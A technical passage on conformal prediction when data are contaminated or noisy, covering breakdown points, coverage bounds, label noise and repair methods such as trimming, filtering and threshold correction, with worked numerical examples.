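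Their simulation made the tail index depend on the input. There were ten inputs, each uniform between $-1$ and 1, and the response was Student-t noise with a scale that depended on the first two inputs and with

$$\nu(x)=3+\frac{7}{1+\exp(4x_1+1.2)}$$

degrees of freedom. This falls from 9.6 at $x_1=-1$ to just over 3 at $x_1=1$. They issued upper bounds at levels from 99.9% to 99.999%, using 1,000 to 10,000 calibration points and 100 repetitions.

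At most of these levels, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite bounds. When the starting quantiles were exactly right, the plain estimate $s_p$ covered too little with small calibration sets and at the highest levels, while the confidence-interval version reached the target on average in every setting if it used the profile likelihood, which allows asymmetric intervals. It covered more than necessary at the lower levels. With quantiles from a neural network, it fell slightly short only at 99.999% with 10,000 calibration points, and with a badly chosen linear model it still covered enough. These are averages over all inputs, so they do not show whether coverage was equal for light-tailed and heavy-tailed inputs.

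In the most extreme setting, with 1,000 calibration points at the 99.999% level, the method must compute a 99.9995% confidence limit for a 99.9995% quantile from 50 scores. The numerical search failed in 85% of these runs. It failed in at most 2% of runs with about 3,160 points and never with 10,000. When the search fails, Pasche and colleagues recommend changing $u$ slightly or otherwise using a bootstrap interval, which always gave a finite answer but covered slightly too little at the highest levels.

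They then forecast the daily flow of the river Aare at Bern one day ahead, calibrating on 10 years of data and testing on the next 38. They gave more weight to calibration days from the same season, since summer floods are larger. At the two highest levels, the ordinary conformal bounds were infinite but the extrapolated bounds were finite. With every forecasting model they tried, the flow exceeded the extrapolated bounds less often than the target allowed. But at 99.99%, a bound with exactly the right coverage would be exceeded only 1.4 times on average in 38 years, and not at all about a quarter of the time, so even a test of this length provides little evidence about coverage at that level.

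## What corrupted data do to coverage and width

When a loose cable or another fault corrupts some of the data, the aim is to cover 90% of the clean responses with intervals no wider than necessary. Below, coverage means coverage of clean responses unless stated otherwise.

### Corrupted training data

If only the training data contain outliers, the calibration scores and the score of a new clean response are still exchangeable, so the intervals cover at least 90% of clean responses, but they may be much wider.

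In version A of the running example, one training input mistyped as 50 instead of 5 changes the least-squares line from $2+3x$ to about $5.6+1.5x$. With a large clean calibration set and absolute residuals as scores, the half-width is about 3.7, compared with 2.43 for the correct line. Marginal coverage is 90% in both cases. But at $x=5$ the corrupted line is 3.8 too low, and coverage drops from 67% to about 49%.

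*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* measures a model's sensitivity to bad training data with a constant $L$, defined so that replacing any $k$ of $n$ training points changes the prediction by at most $Lk/n$ at every input. If every prediction moves by at most $c$, then every calibration score moves by at most $c$, and so does the score at any given rank. Corrupting a share $\delta_{\text{train}}$ of the training data therefore changes the half-width by at most about $L\,\delta_{\text{train}}$. A further term, which shrinks as the training set grows, accounts for the random number of corrupted points.

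Least squares has no finite $L$, because one absurd response can move the line any distance. Linear quantile regression with a penalty on the squared coefficients does have one:

$$L=\frac{2B^2\max(\tau,1-\tau)}{\lambda},$$

where $B$ is the greatest length of the input vector, $\tau$ the quantile level and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. This works because the pull of a response under the pinball loss doesn't grow with the size of its error.

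The paper's simulation has five inputs, each uniform between $-1$ and 1, and the response is $\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2^2-x_3/2$ plus standard normal noise. The model is a median regression on 36 functions of the inputs with $\lambda=0.1$. For these functions $B^2=31$, so the formula gives $L=310$. As a growing share of the 5,000 training points was replaced with copies of one extreme point whose response was $-80$, the largest change in any test prediction was about 56 times that share. Corrupting 1% of the data therefore changed the most affected prediction by about 0.56 noise standard deviations, compared with the formula's limit of 3.1. The formula has to hold for every possible corruption, and this simulation included only one.

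### How far the threshold can move

Now suppose that the model is exact and that a share $\delta$ of the calibration points is corrupted. Let $F(t)$ be the share of clean scores at or below $t$, and $G(t)$ the share of corrupted scores at or below $t$. Since $G(t)$ is between 0 and 1 whatever the outliers look like,

$$(1-\delta)F(t)\;\le\;(1-\delta)F(t)+\delta G(t)\;\le\;(1-\delta)F(t)+\delta.$$

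The middle expression is the share of all calibration scores at or below $t$. In a large calibration set, the threshold $q$ is the value of $t$ at which this share reaches $1-\alpha$. Solving for $F$ gives

$$\frac{1-\alpha-\delta}{1-\delta}\;\le\;F(q)\;\le\;\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\delta}.$$

The threshold therefore lies between two quantiles of the clean scores. Outliers whose scores are all zero push it to the lower quantile, and outliers whose scores all exceed the upper quantile push it to the upper one, no matter how large those scores are. $F(q)$ is also the coverage, so the same inequality limits how far coverage can differ from 90%.

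The table applies this to 90% intervals. Half-widths are in units of $\sigma(x)$, and the last column uses the Student-t noise of version B.

| $\delta$ | Smallest half-width, normal noise | Largest half-width, normal noise | Range of coverage | Largest half-width, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 90% | 1.36 |
| 0.01 | 1.64 | 1.69 | 89.9–90.9% | 1.42 |
| 0.05 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 89.5–94.7% | 1.80 |
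| 0.09 | 1.60 | 2.54 | 89.0–98.9% | 3.26 |
| 0.099 | 1.59 | 3.26 | 88.9–99.9% | 7.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | unlimited | 88.9–100% | unlimited |

At these rates, outliers can narrow the intervals only slightly, but they can widen them enormously as $\delta$ approaches $\alpha$. Once a tenth of all scores can be arbitrarily large, the 90% quantile can be too. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong, and for split conformal prediction it equals $\alpha$. A 99% interval breaks down at 1% corruption and a 99.9% interval at 0.1%, so users who need higher coverage can tolerate less corruption.

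The widening is worse in version B because heavy-tailed scores are sparse near the threshold, so a small change in level takes it a long way. If $r_0$ is the lowest density of the clean scores between the two limits, the threshold moves by at most

$$\frac{\delta(1-\alpha)}{(1-\delta)\,r_0}.$$

For normal noise, this gives 0.39 at $\delta=0.05$, where the exact maximum is 0.29, and 2.8 at $\delta=0.09$, where the exact maximum is 0.90. The quantiles are therefore the better choice when the clean distribution is known.

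The number of outliers varies from one finite calibration set to another, so a 90% interval can break down even when the corruption rate $\delta$ is below 10%. With 999 points, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, so 100 huge scores are enough to make it a corrupted score. At $\delta=0.09$ we expect 90 corrupted points, but about one calibration set in seven has 100 or more.

Group-wise calibration is also more fragile than a single threshold if the outliers cluster. Suppose we divide version A into five equal groups and 5% of all calibration points are outliers, all with inputs between 4 and 5. They make up about a fifth of that group, well above the breakdown point, so the intervals there could be arbitrarily wide. With normalised scores and a single threshold for all inputs, the half-width would rise to at most $1.94\,\sigma(x)$.

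In version C, $\delta$ equals $\alpha$, but the threshold rises only to 1.95, because the outliers are centred on the true line and 46% of them have scores below the threshold. Even if the outliers' standard deviation were $100\,\sigma(x)$, the threshold would be only about 3.0, since a few would still land close to the line.

### Why large outliers raise coverage and small ones lower it

The conformal guarantee applies to the contaminated mixture, so the intervals cover 90% of clean and corrupted responses combined. In version C, they contain 94.9% of clean responses and 46% of corrupted ones, and $0.9\times 94.9+0.1\times 46\approx 90$. Corrupted points with large scores account for most of the 10% of responses that the intervals can miss, so fewer clean responses are missed.

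Corrupted points with unusually small scores instead make the intervals too narrow. Suppose someone fills in missing responses in the calibration set with the model's own predictions, which gives those points a score of zero. If half the set is filled in this way, $F(q)$ falls to $(1-0.1-0.5)/0.5=0.8$, so the intervals shrink to $\pm1.28\,\sigma(x)$ and cover only 80% of real responses.

This is as bad as coverage can get at that rate. At most a share $\alpha$ of all responses in the mixture falls outside the intervals, and clean responses make up a share $1-\delta$ of the mixture. Even if every miss is a clean response, the share of clean responses missed is at most $\alpha/(1-\delta)$, and therefore

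$$\text{clean coverage}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\alpha}{1-\delta}.$$

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove this for calibration sets of any size in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. The points must be independent, but each may have its own contaminating distribution. Corrupting 5% of the calibration set can lower coverage by at most half a percentage point, and corrupting 20% can lower it by at most 2.5 points, but at 20% the intervals may be arbitrarily wide.

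The argument assumes that corruption only adds foreign points to a randomly thinned clean sample, so it fails if someone selectively removes clean points. Suppose a technician deletes the 1% of readings with the largest errors. No mixture with $\delta<1$ describes the remaining data, because they include no clean readings with errors that large. Barber and colleagues have another bound for such cases. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the distance is 0.01, and the bound allows coverage to fall by two percentage points. Coverage actually falls by 0.9 points, because the 90% quantile of the remaining scores is the 89.1% quantile of the original ones.

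Clarkson and colleagues bound coverage on both sides:

$$1-\alpha-\delta\,\mathbb{E}[G(q)-F(q)]\;\le\;\text{clean coverage}\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}+\delta\,\mathbb{E}[F(q)-G(q)].$$

The averages are over the random threshold $q$. If corrupted scores tend to be larger than clean ones, $G(q)$ is below $F(q)$, and the lower bound is at least $1-\alpha$. Users rarely know $F$ and $G$ at the threshold, so Clarkson and colleagues also give a version that replaces the differences with the largest vertical gap between the two functions. In version C that gap is 0.50, which puts coverage between 85% and 95% for a large calibration set. The upper limit is nearly exact. The lower limit is too pessimistic because the gap doesn't show whether corrupted or clean scores are larger. The bound from Barber and colleagues is higher, at 88.9%. The gap version gives the tighter lower bound only when the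 gap is less than $\alpha/(1-\delta)$, which is 0.11 here.

### A test with outliers of different sizes

Clarkson and colleagues simulated a linear regression in which a share $\delta$ of the responses had noise with standard deviation $\sigma_2$ and the rest had standard normal noise. They fitted a linear model, calibrated its prediction intervals on contaminated data using absolute residuals, and measured coverage on 1,000 clean test responses, repeating each setting 100 times. With $\delta=0.2$, coverage was below the 90% target when $\sigma_2$ was less than about 1 and above it when $\sigma_2$ was greater.

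The mixture formula gives the expected size of these effects for an exact model and a large calibration set. At $\delta=0.2$, coverage is 87.5% at both $\sigma_2=0$ and $\sigma_2=0.5$, then rises to 98.2% at $\sigma_2=3$ and 99.9% at $\sigma_2=5$. Corrupted points half as spread out as clean ones therefore reduce coverage almost as much as corrupted points with no spread, which reduce it the most.

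Clarkson and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction has some built-in robustness to large outliers but no similar guarantee for small ones. Their proof of over-coverage assumes only that corrupted scores tend to be larger. Their condition for under-coverage also requires $G$ to exceed $F$ by at least $1/(\delta(n+1))$ at every possible score. No two distributions can satisfy this, because both functions approach 1 for large scores. But under-coverage only requires a gap that large at the thresholds likely to occur. With $\delta=0.2$ and 1,000 calibration points, the required gap is about 0.005, so under-coverage is easy to produce in practice.

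They also bound the change in the average threshold by

$$\delta\,C(n,k)\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the average distance between corresponding quantiles of the clean and corrupted scores, and $C(n,k)$ is the highest value of the beta density with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* objects that $W_1$ has no upper limit and that $C(n,k)$ grows like $\sqrt n$. For version C, $W_1$ is 1.73, and the bound on the change is 2.4 with 99 calibration points and 7.3 with 999. The actual change is about 0.3. The bound is informative mainly when the outliers differ little from clean data or the calibration set is small.

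### Corruption in both parts

A random split of one corrupted table puts outliers into both parts at about the same rate. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* adds up the effects for absolute residuals. Besides the error from fitting a model to finitely many clean points, the interval's length differs from the ideal by an amount of the order

$$L\left(\delta_{\text{train}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{train}}}}\right)+\frac{1}{(1-\delta)\,r_0}\left(\delta+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

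This holds for any outliers as long as $\delta<\alpha$. More data reduce the terms that contain a sample size but not the contamination terms.

The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form for a problem with no inputs, where the response is an unknown centre plus noise. If 5% of the training data may be corrupted, two normal distributions with centres 0.13 standard deviations apart can produce the same contaminated distribution, given suitable outliers, so no amount of training data would show which centre is the true one. With symmetric noise, misplacing the centre by 0.13 standard deviations widens a 90% interval by less than 1%, so the proof uses skewed noise, for which the length changes in proportion to the error. The proof covers almost any way of estimating the centre, but only with the ordinary conformal threshold, so it does not rule out improvements from trimming the calibration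 scores.

The five-input simulation placed the same extreme point, with response $-80$, among the 5,000 training points, the 5,000 calibration points, or both. Training corruption lengthened the intervals steadily. Calibration corruption had a modest effect at first and a very large one as $\delta$ approached 0.1. Beyond that point, the threshold is still finite because the planted response is finite, but it is a score of about 80, which makes the intervals about 160 long, compared with an ideal length of 3.29. When both parts contained outliers, the effects compounded.

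Reaching this state takes 500 planted points among the 5,000 calibration points. At $\delta=0.095$ we expect 475, but about one repetition in eight would have 500 or more. The average length over the paper's 20 repetitions can therefore jump before $\delta$ reaches 0.1.

Less extreme outliers did less damage. The paper tested the four families of replacement points (mean shift, variance inflation, heavy tails, and shifted inputs with extra noise) on the simulated data and on four real datasets:

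| Dataset | Response | Training points | Calibration points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | age | 1,670 | 1,670 |
| California Housing | house price | 8,256 | 8,256 |
| CPU Small | processor activity | 3,276 | 3,276 |
| YearPredictionMSD | release year of a song | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Only the calibration data contained outliers in these tests. The intervals generally widened as $\delta$ and the severity grew, often sharply near $\delta=0.1$. For most values of $\delta$ below 0.1, they were narrower than the intervals produced when every planted point had a score of 200.

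A mean shift caused the largest change on every real dataset and with all three scores tested (absolute, normalised and conformalized quantile regression). A large shift gives nearly every corrupted point a large score, whereas inflated variance and heavy tails leave some corrupted points near the centre, as in version C.

The choice of score mattered most in the simulated family with shifted inputs. Absolute residuals and conformalized quantile regression gave much larger changes in interval length than normalised scores. This is probably because the corrupted inputs lie far outside the training range, where the fitted noise level may be large, and dividing by it makes the scores smaller. This effect is unreliable, because the fitted noise level can just as well be too small far from the data.

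### Noise in every response

The bound $\alpha/(1-\delta)$ is useless if every recorded response is slightly wrong, since $\delta$ is then 1. An instrument with limited precision produces such data, as does a panel of human raters. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, asked when intervals calibrated on noisy responses still cover the true ones. (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, extend the theory.)

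They prove that the intervals still cover at least 90% of true responses if the noise only spreads the responses out. For conformalized quantile regression, the requirements are:

- The true responses at each input have a symmetric distribution with one peak.
- The added noise is symmetric, single-peaked and independent of the response.
- The fitted lower and upper quantiles lie on the correct sides of the median.

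The noise moves some responses up across a threshold above the median and others down, but more move up because the density is higher on the side nearer the median. Large scores therefore become more common, and the threshold rises. A similar theorem covers normalised residuals for a model that predicts the average response exactly, if the noise makes large deviations from that average more likely.

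In these cases coverage does not fall below the target, but the intervals are too wide. Suppose the measurement error in version A is normal with standard deviation $\sigma(x)/2$. The noisy responses then have standard deviation $1.12\,\sigma(x)$, so the 90% intervals become $\pm 1.84\,\sigma(x)$ and cover 93.4% of true responses. If the measurement error is as large as the natural variation, the intervals are 41% too wide and cover 98%.

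Einbinder and colleagues then tested six kinds of noise. They generated responses with the count generator with rare large outliers that Kato and colleagues also use, but replaced its single input with the average of 100 inputs. They fitted quantile forests to 8,000 noisy points, calibrated on another 2,000, and measured coverage on 5,000 clean points. They repeated the experiment 50 times.

| Noise added to the response | Coverage of true responses |
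|---|---|
| Standard normal | above 90% |
| Student-t with 1 degree of freedom | above 90% |
| Skewed, with mean zero | above 90% |
| Moves responses away from the overall mean | above 90% |
| Always positive | below 90% |
| Moves responses up to halfway towards the overall mean | below 90% |

The positive noise shifted the fitted quantiles upwards, which misplaced the intervals and caused under-coverage. When only the calibration data were noisy, the positive noise no longer caused under-coverage, but noise that pulled responses towards the mean still did, because it made the calibration scores too small.

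On real data, Einbinder and colleagues predicted how people rate the beauty of photographs on a scale from 1 to 10. The true response was the average rating from about 200 people, and the noisy one was the average from 10 of them chosen at random. They trained on 34,000 noisy ratings, calibrated on 7,778 more, and tested on 7,778 true ones. Calibrating on noisy ratings gave wider intervals that covered more than 90% of the true averages, both with absolute residuals and with conformalized quantile regression. Averaging over fewer raters mostly adds spread, so the theorems predict this result.

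Noise that pulls responses towards the middle can reduce coverage, and it is not so unusual. Raters may avoid the ends of a scale, and some databases fill gaps with averages. If every recorded response in version A lay a quarter of the way from its true value towards the model's prediction, the 90% intervals would shrink to $\pm1.23\,\sigma(x)$ and cover only 78% of true responses. Einbinder and colleagues nevertheless argue that correcting for noisy responses is unnecessary except for pathological data or noise. They prove that for any noise there is a score function that makes coverage worse than with clean calibration data, but they regard such cases as contrived.

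## Repairing intervals built from corrupted data

Leaving a corrupted calibration set alone is often reasonable, because outliers with large scores make the intervals too wide but keep coverage of clean data above the target. A user who wants narrower intervals, or who suspects outliers with small scores, can choose among several repairs, all of which concern the calibration set. Corrupted training data call for a robust fit, such as a Student-t likelihood or quantile regression. The numerical examples below assume that the model is exact.

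### Running the method at a stricter level

With a share $\delta$ of outliers in the calibration set, ordinary intervals miss at most $\alpha/(1-\delta)$ of clean responses. Running the method at the miscoverage level

$$\alpha' = \alpha(1-\delta)$$

cancels the extra factor, so the intervals miss at most $\alpha$ of clean responses. For a 90% target and $\delta=0.05$, the user runs the method at 90.5%. The correction needs an upper bound on $\delta$ and no other information about the outliers. A bound that is too low does limited harm. If the user assumes 5% and the true share is 20%, the intervals miss at most $0.095/0.8=11.9\%$ of clean responses, compared with 12.5% without the correction.

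The table shows the effect on 90% intervals with normal noise and a large calibration set. Half-widths are in units of $\sigma(x)$.

| Calibration set | Assumed $\delta$ | Ordinary half-width | Clean coverage | Corrected half-width | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.05 | 1.645 | 90% | 1.67 | 90.5% |
| 5% outliers, all with score zero | 0.05 | 1.62 | 89.5% | 1.645 | 90% |
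| 5% outliers, all with huge scores | 0.05 | 1.94 | 94.7% | 1.98 | 95.3% |
| Version C | 0.1 | 1.95 | 94.9% | 2.03 | 95.8% |
| Half the responses filled in with predictions | 0.5 | 1.28 | 80% | 1.645 | 90% |

The correction always widens the intervals. In version C, where they are already too wide, this moves coverage further from the target. The correction is exactly right when every outlier has a score of zero, so relaxing it safely requires knowing more about the outliers. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* proves that for any level above $\alpha(1-\delta)$, some clean distribution and set of outliers make clean coverage fall below $1-\alpha$ once the calibration set is large enough.

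With a stricter level, huge outliers can also make the intervals arbitrarily wide at a smaller $\delta$. This happens once $\delta$ reaches $\alpha'$, at $\delta=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For a 90% target, that is 9.1% instead of 10%. The stricter level also increases the smallest usable calibration set, from 99 points to 124 for a 99% target with $\delta=0.2$.

Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno (2026), in *Conformal robust set estimation*, prove the same limit of $\alpha/(1-\delta)$ for full conformal regions. They also propose a score that outliers barely affect, the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k$ just over half the sample size. With 10% contamination, this distance stays between the radii of the balls centred at the point that contain 44.4% and 55.6% of the clean distribution. In a two-dimensional simulation with up to 15% of the points in a distant cluster, regions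 based on this score stayed close to the clean region, while regions based on distance from the sample mean shifted towards the cluster. The score is defined for points without inputs, so a regression user would have to adapt it. It also leaves the outliers in the ranking, so the limit on coverage stays the same.

### Discarding the largest scores

Suppose a user has 1,000 calibration scores, discards the 50 largest and calibrates at 90% on the rest. The threshold is then about the 855th smallest score. If all 50 discarded scores were outliers and the rest are clean, the threshold covers 855 of the 950 clean scores, or 90%. If the calibration set had no outliers, it covers 855 of 1,000 clean scores, or 85.5%. Discarding the top 5% is therefore the same as keeping every score and calibrating for 85.5% coverage of the mixture.

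In version C, a user who knows that 10% of the points are outliers might discard the 10% of points with the highest scores. Only 54% of the discarded points would be outliers, because the other outliers lie close to the line. The half-width would fall from $1.95\,\sigma(x)$ to $1.48\,\sigma(x)$, and clean coverage from 94.9% to 86.0%. Discarding 5.6% of the points would give almost exactly 90% clean coverage, but finding that percentage requires knowing the distribution of the outliers.

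Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found the same over-correction in outlier detection. They start from a reference set of mostly ordinary cases, such as legitimate transactions, and flag a new case if its score is too high. Flagging a legitimate transaction is a false alarm, which corresponds to an interval missing a clean response. On their shuttle dataset, with 5% outliers in the reference set, ordinary calibration produced fewer false alarms than the target allowed, but discarding the largest scores pushed the false alarm rate above the target.

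### Discarding points that look unusual

A user can instead discard points by a separate anomaly score, such as the distance of a point's inputs from the bulk of the data. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) treats this filter as a change of distribution. The points that pass are a sample from the contaminated mixture, conditional on passing. Split conformal prediction is valid for new points from that conditional distribution, but the user wants coverage for points from the clean distribution.

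Let $p_c$ be the share of clean points that pass the filter and $p_d$ the share of outliers that pass. The contamination fraction after filtering is

$$\delta_{\text{keep}}=\frac{\delta\,p_d}{(1-\delta)\,p_c+\delta\,p_d}.$$

If 20% of the data is corrupted ($\delta=0.2$) and a filter keeps clean points with probability $p_c=0.95$ and corrupted points with probability $p_d=0.05$, the corrupted share of the remaining data falls to 1.3%. If the filter keeps both kinds equally often, that share stays at 20% however many points the filter discards. The benefit therefore depends on the ratio $p_d/p_c$.

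The filter also has a cost, because it may change the scores of the clean points. Write $K=1$ if a point passes the filter and $K=0$ otherwise, and let $S$ be its conformal score. Among clean points, the share of scores at or below $t$ changes by

$$\mathbb{P}(S\le t\mid K=1)-\mathbb{P}(S\le t)=\frac{\mathbb{P}(S\le t,\,K=1)-\mathbb{P}(S\le t)\,p_c}{p_c}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbf 1\{S\le t\},K\big)}{p_c}.$$

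The covariance is positive when the points that pass tend to have small scores. The threshold is then too low, and coverage falls even if the data contain no outliers.

In Version A, suppose the filter discards every calibration point with $x>4$ as unusual, and the scores are absolute residuals. The discarded points are the noisiest fifth, so the half-width falls from 2.43 to 1.94, and coverage over all inputs falls from 90% to 84.3%. With normalised scores and the correct $\sigma(x)$, this filter would not reduce coverage. Wang proves that filtering changes the share of clean scores below any threshold by at most $1-p_c$. Discarding the largest scores reaches this limit, since no filter could depend more strongly on the scores.

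Let $\Delta$ be the largest increase in that share caused by the filter. Let $D$ be the largest amount by which the corresponding share for the remaining outliers exceeds the unfiltered clean share. Wang's guarantee is

$$\text{clean coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-(1-\delta_{\text{keep}})\,\Delta-\delta_{\text{keep}}\,D.$$

If the remaining outliers have larger scores than clean points at every level, $D$ is zero and they cannot reduce coverage.

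### Wang's experiments

In Wang's main simulation, the clean data have a standard normal input and the response

$$Y=X+0.6\,(1+0.6|X|)\,\varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ standard normal. The outliers make up 20% of the 320 calibration points. Their inputs centre on 6 instead of 0, and their responses lie very close to the line $Y=X$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The filter uses a score that measures how steeply the estimated log density of the inputs changes at a point, which for normal inputs grows with the distance from the centre. Wang fitted the model and the anomaly score on separate clean data and averaged over 100 repetitions with a 90% target.

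| Calibration set | Clean points kept | Outliers kept | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 100% | 87.1% |
| Strict filter | 94.9% | 0.003% | 88.6% |
| Medium filter | 97.5% | 0.006% | 89.1% |
| Lenient filter | 99.0% | 0.026% | 89.5% |
| Clean points only | 100% | | 89.8% |

All three filters remove nearly every outlier. Coverage is highest with the lenient filter because it discards the fewest clean points. The discarded clean points have extreme inputs, where the noise is largest, so losing them lowers the threshold. The covariance term predicts a coverage loss of 1.4 percentage points for the strict filter and 0.4 for the lenient one.

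The outliers have scores near zero, which lowers coverage as much as 20% contamination can. Coverage without filtering was 87.1%, within chance variation of the theoretical minimum of $1-0.1/0.8=87.5\%$. A user who knew that $\delta$ was at most 0.2 could therefore have reached 90% by running ordinary calibration at the 92% level, without identifying any outliers. Fitting the filter's anomaly score also required clean data, and a user with such data could hold some back and calibrate on them directly.

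Wang also tested conditions in which filtering should fail. When the filter kept 94.2% of clean points and 94.3% of outliers, the contamination fraction stayed at 20% and clean coverage was 87.5%. In simulations with 30% contamination, Wang moved the outliers farther and farther from the clean data. Coverage rose from 85.9% when the filter kept every outlier to 90.2% when it kept none.

When only the responses were corrupted, unfiltered intervals covered 99.98% of clean responses. With 20% contamination, a 90% interval is past its breakdown point. A filter that uses only the inputs cannot help, because the outliers' inputs are no different from those of clean points. A filter that also uses the responses could find the outliers, but it would tend to discard clean points with large errors too. Lowering the miscoverage level would only widen the intervals further.

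Adding calibration data does not correct for a filter that distorts the clean scores. With 10,000 calibration points and a strict filter, coverage on clean data was 88.9%.

Wang's test on census records suggests that filters may often do very little in practice. The task was to predict employment from the 2018 American Community Survey, with California as the clean population and records from Texas, New York and Florida as contamination at rates of 10% to 30%. Because this is classification, the method outputs sets of labels instead of intervals. When the contamination was an equal mixture of the three other states, filters using three common anomaly scores kept about 95% of the Californian records and about 95% of the others. Across all sources and rates, filtering changed coverage by at most 0.05 percentage points. There was also little to repair, because the unfiltered sets already had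 about 90% coverage.

The user should choose the filter's cut-off on separate data. If the same calibration set determines both the cut-off and the threshold, the rank argument behind the guarantee fails. Wang gives a replacement bound for a fixed list of $k$ candidate cut-offs, which holds with probability $1-\beta$ and subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2k/\beta)}{2n_{\text{keep}}}}$$

from the guaranteed coverage, where $n_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of points kept. With ten candidates, $\beta=0.05$ and 300 points kept, this is 10 percentage points. With 10,000 points kept, it is 1.7.

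### Correcting the threshold for known response noise

Filters are useless when every recorded response is slightly wrong, because no clean points remain to keep. If the user knows the distribution of the recording errors, it is possible to estimate the threshold that clean responses would have given. Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, do this for neural networks that estimate a patient's age from an X-ray. They make two assumptions:

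- Given the true response, the recorded response does not depend on the inputs.
- The error is additive, with a known distribution $k$, such as a normal distribution with known standard deviation.

An instrument with the same precision for every reading satisfies both assumptions, but one whose error grows with $x$ violates the first, because $x$ then helps predict the size of the error.

For a threshold $q$, let $C_q(X)$ be the interval for a patient with X-ray $X$, and let $p(y)$ be the density of true ages. Define

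$$M_q(\ell,y)=\mathbb{P}\big(\ell\in C_q(X)\mid Y=y\big)\,p(y),$$

which measures how often patients of true age $y$ receive an interval that contains the age $\ell$. Coverage of true ages is the total of the entries with $\ell=y$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y\in C_q(X)\big)=\int M_q(\ell,\ell)\,d\ell.$$

The calibration data contain only recorded ages. Each recorded age mixes patients whose true ages lie nearby, so the same quantity computed from recorded ages is a blurred copy of $M_q$. Under the two assumptions, the blur is exactly a convolution with $k$, which is a weighted average over neighbouring ages. The procedure reverses it:

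1. Start from the ordinary threshold, computed with the recorded ages.
2. Lower the threshold by 0.05.
3. Compute the blurred quantity from the calibration set, using narrow bins of ages.
4. Undo the blur numerically, with a penalty that keeps the solution stable.
5. Add up the entries with $\ell=y$ to estimate the coverage of true ages.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate falls below 90%, then return to the previous threshold.

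Cohen and colleagues tested this on two sets of medical images. They added normally distributed errors to the calibration ages, with a standard deviation one fifth that of the true ages. The model predicted a mean and a standard deviation, and the scores were normalised residuals. The table gives averages over six trials, with coverage measured on true ages.

| Dataset | Calibration | Threshold | Average length | Coverage |
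|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | True ages | 2.48 | 0.58 | 90.0% |
| Chest X-rays | Recorded ages | 3.73 | 0.95 | 96.1% |
| Chest X-rays | Recorded ages, corrected | 2.53 | 0.67 | 90.6% |
| Hand X-rays | True ages | 2.40 | 0.66 | 90.1% |
| Hand X-rays | Recorded ages | 3.31 | 0.94 | 94.1% |
| Hand X-rays | Recorded ages, corrected | 2.42 | 0.74 | 90.1% |

The corrected thresholds are within about 2% of those from true ages, but the reported interval lengths are 12% to 16% greater. These figures are inconsistent, because length is proportional to the threshold when there is a single fitted model. The thresholds are probably more reliable, since they agree with the coverage figures.

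Assuming the wrong noise level had a moderate effect on coverage. Assuming 0.15 instead of 0.2 gave 91.5% coverage on the chest X-rays, and assuming 0.25 gave 88.5%. On the hand X-rays, coverage stayed between 89.7% and 90.8%. The corrected threshold is an estimate and lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, so a user who is unsure of the noise level should assume a low one.

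Cohen and colleagues also estimate the noise level when the training ages are noisy too. The model's predicted variance then includes both natural variation and recording error. For patients whose age is easy to predict, the natural variation should be close to zero, so the average of the smallest 1% of predicted variances estimates the variance of the recording error. The estimates were 0.205 for a true level of 0.2 and 0.314 for a true level of 0.3, and the corrected intervals covered 90.0% and 90.5% of true ages.

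This estimate fails if every input has substantial natural noise. Suppose the natural noise has standard deviation 1 at every input and the instrument adds an error with standard deviation 0.5. The smallest predicted variances would be about 1.25. The method would attribute all of that variance to the instrument, so the corrected intervals would be far too narrow.

### Why contaminated data cannot settle the question

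The user cannot determine from the calibration set alone how much of the noise is natural or what fraction of clean points an interval contains. Suppose the recorded z-scores follow a standard normal distribution and the user knows that 20% of the points are outliers. If the outliers are the 20% of points closest to zero, the interval $\pm1.645$ contains 70 of every 80 clean points, or 87.5%. If they are the 20% furthest from zero, the interval contains every clean point. The recorded data have the same distribution in both cases, so collecting more data of this kind would not help the user tell them apart.

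Wang gives an even simpler example, in which scores are either 0 or 1, each occurs half the time, and 20% of the points are outliers. The clean scores might also be evenly split, or 62.5% of them might be 1 and all the outliers 0, since $0.8\times0.625=0.5$. A threshold of 0 covers 50% of clean points in the first case and 37.5% in the second.

Every repair therefore needs information from outside the calibration set. Lowering the miscoverage level requires a bound on $\delta$ and protects against the worst case that the bound allows. Wang also shows how to turn bounds on each term of the filtering guarantee into a certified minimum coverage. In the main simulation, the lenient filter gave 89.5% coverage, but the certified minimum was only 72.8%. With 10,000 calibration points and the strict filter, the certified minimum was 84.6%. Both minimums are lower than the 87.5% that unfiltered calibration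 guarantees from the bound on $\delta$ alone.

### Checking some of the points by hand

A laboratory can often repeat a measurement or inspect an instrument's log to find out whether a reading is clean. Bashari and colleagues suggest checking a small number of points, such as the 50 with the largest scores, and discarding only the confirmed outliers. If the calibration set has no outliers, this method discards nothing and coverage stays at 90%, whereas discarding the top 5% without checking would lower it to 85.5%.

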